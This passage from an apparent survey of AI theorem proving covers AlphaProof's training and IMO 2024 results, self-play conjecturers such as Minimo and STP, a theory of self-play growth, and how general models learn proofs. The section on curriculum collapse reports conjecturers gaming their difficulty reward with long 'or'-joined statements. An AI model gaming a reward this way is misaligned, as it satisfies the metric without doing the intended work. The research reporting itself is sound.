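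Hubert and colleagues set τ to 200, which nearly cancels the effect of π. A tactic with a probability of 0.001 gets 97% of the bonus it would get with a probability of 1. The network therefore guides the search mainly by proposing tactics and estimating the remaining distance to a proof.

Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits a goal into independent parts, only the longest branch counts. The earlier proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P" uses three tactics, `constructor` and two `exact` lines, but scores −2. A 21-tactic proof that starts by splitting the goal into two parts of ten tactics each scores −11, but one that starts by splitting it into parts of one and nineteen scores −20. Training therefore favours splits into parts of similar difficulty. During the search, AlphaProof works first on whichever part looks hardest, because the proof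 needs all of them.

When a proof attempt succeeds, AlphaProof adds its state-tactic pairs to a store of up to 60 million pairs. It discards failed attempts. Each training batch draws 90% of its pairs from the store and 10% from Mathlib throughout the roughly 1 million training steps. Kripner and Straka also mix in human proofs, which they say makes training more stable.

The matchmaker chooses problems based on how recent attempts went. New statements and those AlphaProof solves on only some attempts get full weight. A statement still unsolved after eight attempts drops to a tenth of that weight, and one proved twelve times in a row drops to a thousandth. The matchmaker never selects a disproved statement again. False or trivial translations therefore leave the curriculum, usually quickly. The number of search rounds allowed for a statement also rises with each recent failure, from 250 to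 a maximum of 16,000.

As training went on, the undecided share of the 80 million statements kept shrinking and the search became more efficient. The final network solved about 30% of historical IMO problems with 300 search rounds, while earlier versions solved a smaller share even with far longer searches.

### Training on one problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps learning during the test, a method Hubert and colleagues call test-time RL. It starts from a single target statement and builds a training curriculum specific to it.

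Gemini writes variants of the target, guided by 791 curated pairs of problems and variants. It might simplify the problem, generalise it, suggest a lemma or look for an analogy. For example, if the target were a² + b² + c² ≥ ab + bc + ca for all real numbers, one variant could set c to zero, another could assume a ≥ b ≥ c, and a third could be the lemma (a − b)² ≥ 0. A separate program systematically changes the assumptions and goals. Lean rejects any variant with faulty syntax, and the more promising of the rest seed further variants, for up to 15 rounds. This produces hundreds of thousands of distinct statements for each target.

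A copy of the main network then goes through the same RL loop on this collection, with the target included. Mathlib and proofs that AlphaProof found in the main phase make up 25% of each batch. Training on a target stops as soon as AlphaProof proves it. The variants don't have to be true, because AlphaProof can also learn from disproving them.

*Aristotle* (2025) describes a similar approach in a prover from the company Harmonic, whose model is retrained on searches from its own attempts at the problem and at lemmas that its reasoning stage has proposed. AlphaProof's variants come from outside the proof attempt and include many statements that a proof would never need.

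| Stage | Background text | Problem statements | Proofs | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Human: 300 billion tokens | None | Human, where the text contains them | None |
| Fine-tuning | None added | Human: Mathlib | Human: 300,000 steps from Mathlib | None; the network imitates |
| Main RL | None added | Both: 1 million human problems in 80 million machine translations, plus 3,500 formalized by people | Machine, with Mathlib as 10% of each batch | Machine: Lean |
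| Test-time RL | None added | Both: a human target and machine-made variants | Machine, with Mathlib as part of each batch | Machine: Lean |

The table leaves out the indirect human contribution that came through Gemini, which translated the problems and wrote most of the variants. Gemini had learned from a vast amount of human writing, so the statements in the last two rows draw on more human text than AlphaProof's own network processed.

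### Results and cost

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on three sets of problems that people had formalized. MiniF2F has high-school competition problems, formal-imo has 258 non-geometry problems from past IMOs, and PutnamBench-test has 189 Putnam problems from even-numbered years. The computing budget is an average per problem.

| Method | Budget per problem | miniF2F-test | formal-imo | PutnamBench-test |
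|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time RL | 50 TPU days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time RL | 500 TPU days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The best earlier prover in the comparison, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, had solved 5.3% of PutnamBench-test. AlphaProof's lead was already large at two TPU-minutes, so most of it came from the main training phase. Further gains took far more compute. Raising the budget 360-fold, from two TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours, added about ten points on formal-imo. The first stage of test-time RL multiplied the budget by another hundred and added ten more points. The published results for search alone stop at 12 TPU-hours, so they don't show how much of the later gain a longer search would have achieved.

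These scores are no longer the best. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October 2026 a general model working in a simple loop with Lean had solved 670 of the 672 problems in the full PutnamBench. AlphaProof has become a component of AlphaProof Nexus, which calls it on smaller goals inside longer proofs, according to *LeanMarathon* (2026).

Translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU days, even though people had already written the originals. The main RL phase, in which the system learned to prove the translated statements, took about 80,000. Reaching the top score on formal-imo with test-time RL took about 129,000 TPU days (500 for each of 258 problems), also more than the whole main RL phase.

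*NanoProof* tests the same design at a much smaller scale. Kripner and Straka pretrained on 10 billion tokens, fine-tuned on 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib, and ran RL on 96,967 machine-translated statements, all with less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing. Their prover solved 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems, compared with 96.3% for AlphaProof at its lowest test-time computing limit. Because *NanoProof* had both less computing and about 1/800 as many statements, the comparison can't separate the effect of computing from the effect of data.

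### The 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad

Historical problems are an imperfect test of a network that may have seen their solutions during pretraining. The 2024 IMO problems avoided this because Hubert and colleagues froze the system before the organisers released them.

Lean experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. The two independent judges, who cared more about whether the system could solve a formal problem than whether it could translate one, agreed to this. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem. In a side experiment, the automatic translator also succeeded on three of the five, problems 1, 2 and 6.

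Four of the problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with access to Python, proposed 500 candidate answers for each, and the correct one was always among them. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6. AlphaProof had practiced disproving false statements during the main RL phase, which was useful here because most of Gemini's answers were wrong.

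AlphaProof proved problems 1, 2 and 6, each with two to three days of test-time RL, but did not solve the two combinatorics problems, 3 and 5. The judges, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, gave each solution full marks. With the geometry problem, the total was 28 points out of 42, the top of the silver-medal range. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that gold began at 29 points, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

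Contestants have four and a half hours for each set of three problems. When Wieser (2024) announced the score on the Lean community's forum in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, the number theorist Kevin Buzzard replied that the students would also have solved far more with three days. The score measures what the system could eventually prove, so it is not a like-for-like comparison with a silver medallist.

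Only five contestants fully solved problem 6, which concerns functions on the rational numbers for which, given any x and y, at least one of two equations must hold. Lemmata, a blogger who analyzed the published proofs in *alphaproof and the imo*, notes that a person would first prove general facts about such a function, for example that it never takes the same value twice. AlphaProof's proof seems to skip these and work through a very long series of cases. Lemmata thinks such tedious work suits a machine with a reliable checker. Gowers was more impressed, and described one non-obvious construction as well beyond what he had thought possible at the time.

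### Why was combinatorics the weakest subject?

Combinatorics deals with counting, arrangements, games and strategies. It was AlphaProof's worst olympiad subject at every budget, and the one the translator handled worst.

| Subject | Correct translations, 50 IMO problems | Proved on formal-imo, 2 TPU minutes | 12 TPU hours | 500 TPU days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 81.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 72.6% |
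| Number theory | 76.9% | 38.6% | 61.3% | 75.7% |
| Combinatorics | 33.3% | 11.2% | 13.5% | 20.3% |

The translation percentages are consistent with successful translations of 13 of 16 algebra problems, 10 of 13 number theory problems and 7 of 21 combinatorics problems. These samples are small, but the gap between combinatorics and the other two subjects is too large to be explained by which problems the testers chose.

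One explanation is the supply of statements. If only a third of combinatorics translations are faithful, many of the rest become false or trivial statements that the matchmaker soon retires, so AlphaProof gets much less practice on real combinatorics than the number of source problems suggests. The 2024 contest is consistent with this explanation, since AlphaProof proved the same three problems that the translator handled. The Putnam results also give it some support. Among the subjects with a reported translation rate, number theory had the highest rates of both translation and proof, and geometry had the lowest of both, though the test set had only 20 geometry problems.

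However, the same feature of a problem could make it hard both to translate and to prove. In problem 5 of the 2024 IMO, a snail named Turbo must cross a board of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns from top to bottom. Monsters hide in 2,022 of the cells, one in every row except the first and last, and no column has more than one. When Turbo meets a monster, he remembers where the monster was, goes back to the top and starts again. Contestants must find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing.

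A child can understand the problem about Turbo the snail, but Lean has no ready-made definition of a snail's strategy. Lemmata sketches a formal version in which an attempt is a path through the grid, Turbo's knowledge is a set of cells, and a strategy is a function that takes all past attempts and current knowledge and returns the next path. The formalizer must then define what it means for a strategy to guarantee success. Google DeepMind's experts failed to produce a correct version within the first day. A proof must also handle these definitions, so it would be long and awkward even for a well-practiced prover.

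Mathlib's tools also favour the other subjects. Hubert and colleagues published AlphaProof's two-step proof of an inequality from the 2020 IMO. The first step cites a standard inequality between averages, and the second calls `nlinarith`, a tactic that searches for algebraic combinations of known facts. Combinatorics has no tactic as powerful. Turbo was also hard outside Lean. Lemmata found that the general models of the time, working in ordinary language, made no progress on it even when told the correct answer.

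Test-time RL partly tests the supply explanation, because it adds hundreds of thousands of variants of a problem that people have translated correctly. Among problems still unsolved after 12 TPU-hours of search, it solved about 42% in algebra, 37% in number theory and only 8% in combinatorics. More statements alone were evidently not enough. But Gemini wrote many of the variants and may have written poor ones for combinatorics, and the network was also weaker at combinatorics when this phase began.

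A direct test would be to train two copies of AlphaProof that differed only in how many faithful combinatorics statements they received. Hubert and colleagues did not report such a test. The shortage of good statements probably contributed, but combinatorics is awkward to express in Lean, and that could by itself explain much of the pattern in both columns.

### Is AlphaProof an AlphaZero for mathematics?

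Google DeepMind's announcement describes AlphaProof as a system that trains itself and combines a pre-trained language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. AlphaZero is the Google DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. In the forum thread that Wieser started, Kim Morrison, a mathematician who works on Lean, judged from the proofs' strange code that AlphaProof was closer to "AlphaZero doing self play against Lean" than to a Gemini model reading human proofs.

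The code was strange. Floris van Doorn, another Lean expert, pointed out that the proof of problem 2 begins by applying induction to the number 12, which it writes as 10 + 2. It then solves the entire problem in the base case, and the remaining case is trivial. No textbook would teach this method, but such detours are common in proofs found by search. Kripner and Straka removed unnecessary tactics from 59% of their prover's multi-step proofs. Because 90% of each batch came from AlphaProof's own successes, its style could drift far from Mathlib's.

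Morrison's description fits the proofs and verdicts, at least in the RL phases, but not the problem statements. Self-play in Go needs only an empty board to start from, and it always supplies an equally strong opponent. AlphaProof started from about a million problems that people supplied, and its matchmaker had to imitate an equal opponent by choosing problems near the limit of the network's ability. Andy Jiang made this objection in the same thread, arguing that a true AlphaZero would receive only Lean's existing library and an instruction to prove theorems, whereas AlphaProof inherits the range of problems that competition authors like to set.

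AlphaProof also differs from AlphaZero, which starts from random play and learns from its losses as well as its wins. AlphaProof started from human text and proofs, keeps Mathlib in every training mix, and learns only from attempts that succeed. Its basic moves are also partly human-made, since people programmed tactics such as `nlinarith`, and the developers added about 100 elementary theorems and several new tactics. In its announcement, Google DeepMind thanks the contributors to Lean and Mathlib and says AlphaProof would not have been possible without them.

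This doesn't show whether AlphaProof needed all its human material. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned without human games, outplayed a version that had started from them, but it could still practise by playing against itself. AlphaProof would have had almost nothing to practise on if Hubert and colleagues had removed the human problems.

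## Can a prover invent its own problems?

AlphaProof's practice statements came from human problems, and AlphaGeometry's generator needed an engine that doesn't exist for most subjects. The alternative is a conjecturer, a model that learns to propose statements for a prover to attempt. The prover trains on its successful proofs, and the conjecturer trains on the statements that gave the prover useful practice.

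*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2023) points out that a prover given too hard a statement has no obvious way to produce easier ones to try first. Dong and Ma (2025) argue in *STP* that training on a fixed list of problems therefore stalls, because the hard problems almost never yield a proof to learn from. In an earlier prover's search for training proofs, 98.5% of the computation produced none. The list also limits what the prover can learn, since practice on school problems is unlikely to teach university-level methods.

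### Minimo: starting from axioms

Minimo, which Gabriel Poesia and three co-workers presented in 2024, uses the least human material. Its network starts from random weights and learns from the axioms of one small area of mathematics, without any existing theorems or text. The developers tried propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. In group theory, for example, the axioms are that the operation is associative, that there is an identity element, and that every element has an inverse.

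Minimo uses constrained decoding to keep the untrained network from writing gibberish. At each step, a program works out which symbols could still lead to a well-formed statement, and the network chooses only among those. After "for all x, x ·", the network may write x or e but not an equals sign. Even the first conjectures are therefore well-formed, although many are false or trivial.

The same network guides the proof search by proposing steps and estimating which paths look promising. Minimo also learns from failed searches, through a technique called hindsight relabelling. Suppose a search fails to prove that the inverse of x · y is y⁻¹ · x⁻¹, but derives (x · y) · (y⁻¹ · x⁻¹) = e along the way. Minimo can then train on this smaller theorem as if it had been the goal, because the search contains a complete proof of it.

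The conjecturer is meant to generate statements that are hard for the current prover but still provable. Which statements qualify changes during training, because one that was hard in one round may be easy in the next. In all three areas, Minimo improved both at proposing true, difficult statements and at proving them. But Dong and Ma note that this small setting allowed only a finite set of proof steps, whereas Lean allows infinitely many, and that training ran for five rounds.

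### STP: starting from a trained prover

Dong and Ma's own system, the Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), works in Lean and runs for about ten times as many rounds. It starts from a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, an open language model that DeepSeek had already trained to write Lean proofs. The same model proposes conjectures and tries to prove them.

The model first learns to write conjectures by training on human-written libraries such as Mathlib. A program finds two theorems in the same file whose proofs use the same lemma. The model receives the lemma and the first theorem with its proof, and learns to write the statement of the second. In self-play, the starting theorems are instead ones the prover has already proved from LeanWorkbook, a collection of problems that a model translated from ordinary language into Lean.

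In each round, the prover makes 32 attempts at every unproved LeanWorkbook statement and at up to the same number of new conjectures. The conjecturer then trains only on conjectures that pass three tests:

- The prover succeeded at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts, which means between 1 and 8 times out of 32.
- A successful proof uses the lemma that the conjecturer received.
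- The conjecture passes a rule-of-thumb filter for elegance.

A conjecture that the prover solves in 20 of 32 attempts is too easy to earn the conjecturer credit. One that it never solves earns no credit either, because Lean's rejection of failed proofs doesn't show whether the conjecture is false or far too hard.

Over 48 rounds, STP generated 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs. It proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, compared with 13.2% for the previous best system. That system used a different model, so a fairer comparison is with expert iteration, which alternates between attempting a fixed list of problems and training on the successes. STP proved clearly more than expert iteration when both started from the same model and made the same number of attempts. Many of LeanWorkbook's statements are false, so no prover could reach 100%. Dong and Ma checked 20 statements that STP had left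 unproved and found only 7 provable, which suggests a maximum between 38.7% and 68.5%.

A parallel experiment in Isabelle, another proof checker, shows why the conjectures helped. At one stage the prover made 2.5 million attempts at the 79,000 LeanWorkbook statements it had not yet proved, and only 131 succeeded. It proved at least 47% of the conjectures, which gave it far more proofs to learn from.

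The gains on other tests were uneven. With 3,200 attempts per problem, STP solved 65.0% of miniF2F, the high-school competition set, compared with 54.9% for DeepSeek's own reinforcement-learning version of the same prover. On ProofNet, a set of university-level problems, it solved 23.9%, compared with 22.0%. It also solved 8 of the 644 problems then in PutnamBench, two more than the best earlier result. STP's starting problems were mostly competition-style, and the gain was largest on problems of that kind. This is weak evidence that self-play can carry a prover beyond the level of its starting problems.

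| Entry | Minimo | STP |
|---|---|---|
| Background text | None; random starting weights | Human: the base model's pretraining |
| Problem statements | Machine, from human axioms | Both: translated human problems, plus 3.6 million conjectures that grew from them |
| Proofs | Machine | Both: Mathlib and earlier machine proofs, then the prover's own |
| Verdicts | Machine: the rules of the formal system | Machine: Lean, plus the human-designed filter on conjectures |

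### How a curriculum collapses

Two of STP's final conjectures illustrate what a conjecturer tends to write. One seed stated that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² when x is between 0 and 1. The conjecturer extended it to (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1, which is a harder problem of the same type. Another seed gave the sum of an infinite series with a particular first term. The conjecturer replaced that term with a variable a and required a to be between 0 and 1, although the formula holds for any real a.

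The third seed stated that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1. The conjecturer turned this into the claim that xⁿ − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1 when divided by x − 1. The seed theorem implies that the remainder is always 0, so the new statement is true but weaker than the seed. Dong and Ma comment that the statement is so odd that it is unlikely to appear in any existing dataset, though they think it may help the model connect algebra with number theory.

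Conjecturers can also drift towards a few topics even when their seeds are varied. *LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura et al., 2025) lists this among STP's weaknesses. STP limits the problem by removing duplicate seeds, dropping some seeds whose lemma appears too often, and reweighting the conjectures used for training. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports a different problem with Minimo, whose conjectures became longer and more complicated instead of deeper.

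Both failures come from the reward. A low pass rate is a sign of difficulty, but a conjecturer can also lower it without any interesting mathematics. Suppose a conjecture joins eight claims with "or" and only one of them is true. A prover that picks a claim at random and tries to prove it will succeed about one time in eight, as it might on a hard theorem. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, found this kind of collapse in long training runs. When they rewarded the conjecturer only for difficulty, more than 80% of its statements eventually had an "or" in the conclusion, compared with less than 10% of the human-derived problems it was meant to help with. The conclusions also became nearly ten times as long.

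### A guide that scores the conjectures

Bailey and colleagues added a third model, called the Guide, to the prover and conjecturer. They began with 5,000 problems that a model had translated into Lean and removed those that another model judged impossible because of translation errors, which left 3,323 targets. They used copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a prover with 7 billion parameters, for all three roles.

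In each round, the conjecturer writes one simpler, related problem for every target the prover has not yet solved. The prover makes eight attempts at each target and each new problem. The conjecturer's reward is the product of two numbers. The first is 1 − s, where s is the share of successful attempts, but it is zero if no attempt succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30% of the batch. The second is the Guide's score, from 0 to 1, for how relevant the problem is to its target and how cleanly it is stated.

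For example, a messy problem that the prover solves once in eight attempts has a difficulty score of 0.875. If the Guide scores it 0.2, the reward is 0.175. A clean problem solved four times in eight has a difficulty score of only 0.5, but with a Guide score of 0.9 its reward is 0.45. The clean problem gets the higher reward even though it is easier, provided it is not among the easiest 30%.

Bailey and colleagues counted a target as solved if any attempt during training succeeded. They fitted a curve to the number of solved targets to estimate where it would level off with unlimited computing. They also tested the method with parts removed.

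| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full system | Levels off at 67.1% of targets, 7% higher than ordinary RL |
| Without the Guide | Levels off at 65.5% |
| With a conjecturer that never trains | Better than ordinary RL, worse than the version without the Guide |
| Without the Guide or any targets for the conjecturer | No better than ordinary RL |

After 6.3 million attempts, the 7-billion-parameter prover had solved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved with four attempts per target. It also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary RL never solved. The system trained on this same fixed list of problems, so the results don't show how well it handles new ones. The Guide's contribution is modest. The gap between 67.1% and 65.5% is not much larger than the 1.1% by which the fitted limit varied when Bailey and colleagues dropped half the data,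 although the full system led throughout training.

The version with a fixed conjecturer resembles AlphaProof's test-time RL, in which an unchanging Gemini model writes the variants. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, the prover soon mastered the problems a fixed conjecturer could generate and ran short of useful ones.

Self-play can also fail because of the prover. Under one common RL method, the prover's attempts at a problem became nearly identical, so it solved each problem either every time or never. Almost no conjectures then had an intermediate pass rate, so the conjecturer had nothing to learn from. Bailey and colleagues avoided this by training the prover only on problems it solved at most half the time.

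People still decided what counts as a good problem. Bailey and colleagues read the conjectures from a long trial run, noted what was wrong with them, and wrote instructions telling the Guide to mark such problems down. The Guide does not learn during training, and they expect a fixed Guide to be inadequate for the hardest problems, where the most useful stepping stones will change as the prover improves.

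### More statements from Mathlib

Onda and colleagues took a simpler approach in LeanConjecturer and did not train the conjecturer. They gave OpenAI's o3, a general model, a file from Mathlib and asked for as many similar theorems as possible, without proofs. A program copied the file's definitions and settings, which o3 tended to get wrong. Lean then checked the syntax, searched for an existing theorem that gave the result, and tried `aesop`, a standard automatic tactic. The new statements were added to o3's input for up to 15 rounds.

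The method produced 12,289 conjectures from 40 files. Lean could parse 10,950 of them, but more than 60% of those repeated something in Mathlib or in an earlier round, leaving 4,130 new ones. `aesop` could not prove 3,776 of the new conjectures. Some of these may be false, since `aesop` fails on false statements as well as on true ones that are too hard for it.

To test whether such conjectures are useful for training, Onda and colleagues took 192 of them about the interior and closure of sets, which are topological operations that remove or add a set's boundary points. The prover, the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, attempted each conjecture 128 times. Training raised the number of successful proofs from 2,285 to 5,307 out of 24,576 attempts, but the number of conjectures proved at least once rose only from 47 to 50, as the prover mainly became more reliable on problems it could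 already solve. Both before and after training, it solved nine of 14 conjectures about a related type of set that was not in the training data.

The conjectures are often shallow. Onda and colleagues single out the conjecture that the closure of a pre-open set is semi-open, which they describe as straightforward to prove. A set is pre-open if it lies inside the interior of its closure, and semi-open if it lies inside the closure of its interior. Taking the closure of both sides of the first condition gives the second condition for the set's closure, so the proof takes one step.

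### Learning what is interesting

A program that could judge whether a conjecture was worth proving would not need a list of targets or an elegance filter. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) tried to learn this judgement in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*. Their environment, FERMAT, lets a program invent definitions as well as statements. The program starts from a few basic concepts, applies nine rules for making definitions and four for making conjectures, and sends the conjectures to Z3, an automatic prover.

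One rule adds "there exists", turning "x × z = y" into "there exists a z such that x × z = y", which means x divides y. Another rule can then count the divisors of y, and requiring that number to be 2 gives the primes. But the rules can combine in a vast number of ways, and most results are dull, so the program needs a score to decide which concepts to develop further.

HR, an early system of this type, used scoring formulas that people wrote. Tsoukalas and colleagues instead had a language model write the formulas as short Python programs. The best programs served as parents for the next generation, and from time to time the model extracted useful pieces from them into a shared library. These formulas led to notably more discoveries in elementary number theory and finite fields than the hand-written ones.

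A discovery in this experiment means reaching a concept on a list of well-known ones that people drew up in advance. The learned score therefore measures how likely a concept is to lead to mathematics that people already value. This may be a useful guide for a conjecturer, but it is far from a machine's independent sense of what matters, because it again depends on human judgments about statements.

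### Theorems as a graph

Chen and Li ask when self-play should work. They treat each theorem as a point in a graph and draw an edge between two theorems if every prover of a given type, such as every model of a certain size, is about as likely to prove one as the other. They model a conjecturer as a random walk that moves from a known theorem to one of its neighbours.

Each round of their algorithm has three steps:

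1. Train the prover on theorems with known proofs, until it proves all but a small fraction ε of them with a success rate of at least p.
2. From each training theorem, step to a random neighbour. By the definition of an edge, success rates on neighbours differ by at most p/2, so the prover can usually prove the new theorem at least p/2 of the time. A few attempts are enough to find a proof.
3. Use these newly proved theorems as the training set for the next round.

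Whether the set of proved theorems grows quickly depends on how well connected the graph is. For the simplest walk, which chooses each neighbour with equal probability, Chen and Li require a constant κ such that, for every finite set A of theorems,

(edges leaving A) ≥ (1/κ) × (total number of edge-ends at theorems in A).

In other words, a fixed share of the connections from any finite body of knowledge must lead outside it. If this holds and ε is below 1/(2κ²), then with high probability the number of theorems the prover can prove after t rounds is at least

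c × [(1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²))]²ᵗ,

where c depends on the starting theorems. The bracket is greater than 1, so this lower bound grows exponentially.

In an infinite tree where every theorem has three neighbours, a set of n theorems has 3n edge-ends. Because a tree has no loops, at most n − 1 edges can join members of the set, and each uses two edge-ends. At least 3n − 2(n − 1) = n + 2 edges therefore lead outside the set, which is more than a third of 3n, so κ = 3 works. The condition on ε then requires the prover to fail on fewer than 1/18, or 5.6%, of its training theorems. If it fails on 1%, the bracket squared is about 1.10, so the bound grows by about 10% per round. If the prover starts with one theorem, the bound guarantees about 109 theorems after 50 rounds and more than 10²⁰ after 500.

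If the theorems instead form an infinite line, each has two neighbours. A block of n consecutive theorems has 2n edge-ends, but only two edges lead outside. The share of edge-ends that lead outside is 1/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no positive κ works for every block. A walk from one theorem can reach at most 101 theorems in 50 rounds and 1,001 in 500. The two graphs look much the same early in training and differ noticeably only in long runs.

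Chen and Li's example of a theorem graph is a ring. Each theorem states that a given element of a finite cyclic group is a power of a fixed element g, and multiplying the element by g gives the next theorem. Neighbours in this graph are easy to compute, but a ring does not satisfy the growth condition.

### Where the assumptions may fail

Small changes to a theorem can greatly change its difficulty. The equation x² + y² = z² has easy whole-number solutions, such as 3, 4 and 5, but proving that x³ + y³ = z³ has none in positive whole numbers is much harder. The theory leaves such pairs unconnected, but a conjecturer then needs a way to find only the actual neighbours. It must also avoid false statements, which have a success rate of zero. In practice, a language model guesses at neighbours, and many of its guesses are false.

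Mathematics may also be clustered, with many connections inside each field and few between fields. A random walk would then spend most of its time in one field. Chen and Li suggest a conjecturer that looks a few steps ahead and favours neighbours whose surroundings overlap least, and they prove that this helps in a special class of clustered graphs. For example, if each cluster has 1,000 theorems and each theorem has five connections to other clusters, an ordinary random walk leaves its cluster on about 0.5% of steps, while their conjecturer leaves on about 83%.

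Their model of training also assumes, optimistically, that a fixed type of network can learn any collection of theorems with known proofs, and that the number of examples it needs does not increase as the collection becomes more varied. A real network has a limited size and can forget. STP, for example, periodically retrained its model from the base version on all the proofs it had found, partly to keep the model from losing earlier skills.

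Finally, the result concerns the number of theorems proved, regardless of their value. Chen and Li acknowledge that a prover could meet the bound by proving ever longer sums, the same weakness that appeared in STP and in the runs without a Guide.

### How far without human seeds?

Of these provers, only Minimo used neither human problems nor human text, and it was limited to three small areas of mathematics. STP generated its conjectures from human competition problems, LeanConjecturer from Mathlib files, and Bailey and colleagues' system from its targets. All three also used models pretrained on human writing, as did Absolute Zero, a self-play system for general models that used no seed problems.

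The closest thing to a test of seeds in Lean is the version of Bailey and colleagues' system in which the conjecturer saw no targets. It wrote many hard but solvable problems, but they did not help solve more of the targets. This version also lacked the Guide, so the result does not isolate the effect of the seeds. The test also favours human seeds, because the targets were mostly problems written by people. A conjecturer that led the prover into sound but unfamiliar mathematics would have scored no better than one that produced nonsense.

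## How do general models learn to prove from human text?

Unlike Minimo, general models train first on as much human writing as their developers can collect, and they learn from their own attempts only late in training. They usually write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean's kernel cannot check, so the developers need another way to tell good proofs from bad ones.

The leading laboratories publish little about this process, and the clearest evidence comes from open models. DeepSeekMath-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned to grade proofs as well as write them. SU-01, a small model from Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities, reached gold-medal level on olympiad problems after brief additional training.

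### From web pages to worked solutions

Developers first pretrain a general model on a broad corpus. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), Raschka describes this stage as giving the model knowledge, which later stages teach it to use. Developers can then continue pretraining on a corpus richer in mathematics, such as MegaMath.

Next, developers fine-tune the model on worked solutions. People rarely write down the false starts and routine checks that lead to a proof, so developers often have a stronger model write the solutions. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) did this for SU-01 in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*. They started from P1-30B-A3B, an open 30-billion-parameter model that already had some skill in science and mathematics. They took mathematical problems from competition books, the olympiad coach Evan Chen's teaching materials,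 the website Art of Problem Solving and a Chinese problem-solving forum. They added science, coding and chat prompts to preserve the model's other abilities.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a much larger model, wrote the solutions. For the mathematical problems, it also critiqued its solutions and then corrected them, so that SU-01 could learn to check and repair a proof. Li and colleagues removed faulty examples and any longer than 8,192 tokens, which left 338,000 examples.

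The order of the examples made a large difference. Li and colleagues measured how surprising the starting model found each solution using perplexity, which is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/2 and 5 if it gives every token 1/5. They trained on the most surprising solutions first and made four passes through the whole set. In a trial on a different mixture of data, this order gave 55.8% on AnswerBench, a test of competition problems with definite answers, compared with 39.5% for a random order and 24.3% for the reverse order. All three scores were below the starting model's 69.2%, because imitating a new style of reasoning can damage skills the model already has.

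The final training run had the same side effect, but the model's proofs improved. ProofBench, a companion test, grades complete proofs.

| Stage of SU-01's training | AnswerBench | ProofBench, basic | ProofBench, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.2% | 33.8% | 6.2% |
| After fine-tuning on worked solutions | 59.8% | 57.6% | 14.8% |
| After RL on final answers | 77.2% | 76.7% | 25.2% |
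| After RL on whole proofs | 77.5% | 77.1% | 38.1% |
| With repeated self-checking during the test | not reported | 91.0% | 49.5% |

The teacher model that wrote the solutions scored 34.3% on the advanced proofs. SU-01 scored far below it after imitating those solutions and slightly above it after RL. SU-01 learned the style of reasoning from imitation, but most of its gain on hard proofs came from its own attempts during RL.

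### Checking the final answer

The check that takes the least compute in RL is comparing the model's final answer with a known one. Li and colleagues used 8,967 problems with checkable answers, and SU-01 made eight attempts at each. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training signal for each attempt was its reward minus the average for that problem. If two of the eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct attempts get +0.75 and the others −0.25. If all eight succeed or all fail, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Li and colleagues therefore removed problems that were too easy or too hard for the model at that point.

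Even this comparison needs care, since a model may write 1/√2 where the answer key has √2/2. The SU-01 system first compares the text of the two answers, then uses a program to test whether they are mathematically equal. It uses another language model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b, only if both checks fail.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) identifies two weaknesses of this reward. First, a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. If a problem asks for the largest possible value of an expression, a model that guesses correctly from a few cases earns as much as one that proves no larger value exists. Second, many theorems have no final answer to compare. For example, a model asked to prove that there are infinitely many primes is given the conclusion and has to produce the argument.

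A model can be good at finding final answers and still be poor at writing proofs. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model of about SU-01's size, scored 78.0% on AnswerBench but only 7.1% on the advanced proofs. Shao and colleagues add that models trained on final answers also judge proofs poorly and often accept arguments with obvious errors.

Rewarding SU-01 for its answers still helped it write proofs. Its advanced ProofBench score rose from 14.8% to 25.2% in a stage that did not grade its reasoning. Training on the worked solutions had probably prepared it for this, because the starting model was already good at finding answers but could prove very little.

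### Training a model to grade proofs

The alternative is to have a model read the whole proof and score it. Shao and colleagues built such a grader from human judgments. They collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, most of which explicitly ask for a proof, and had a DeepSeek model write and revise solutions. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the solutions, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.

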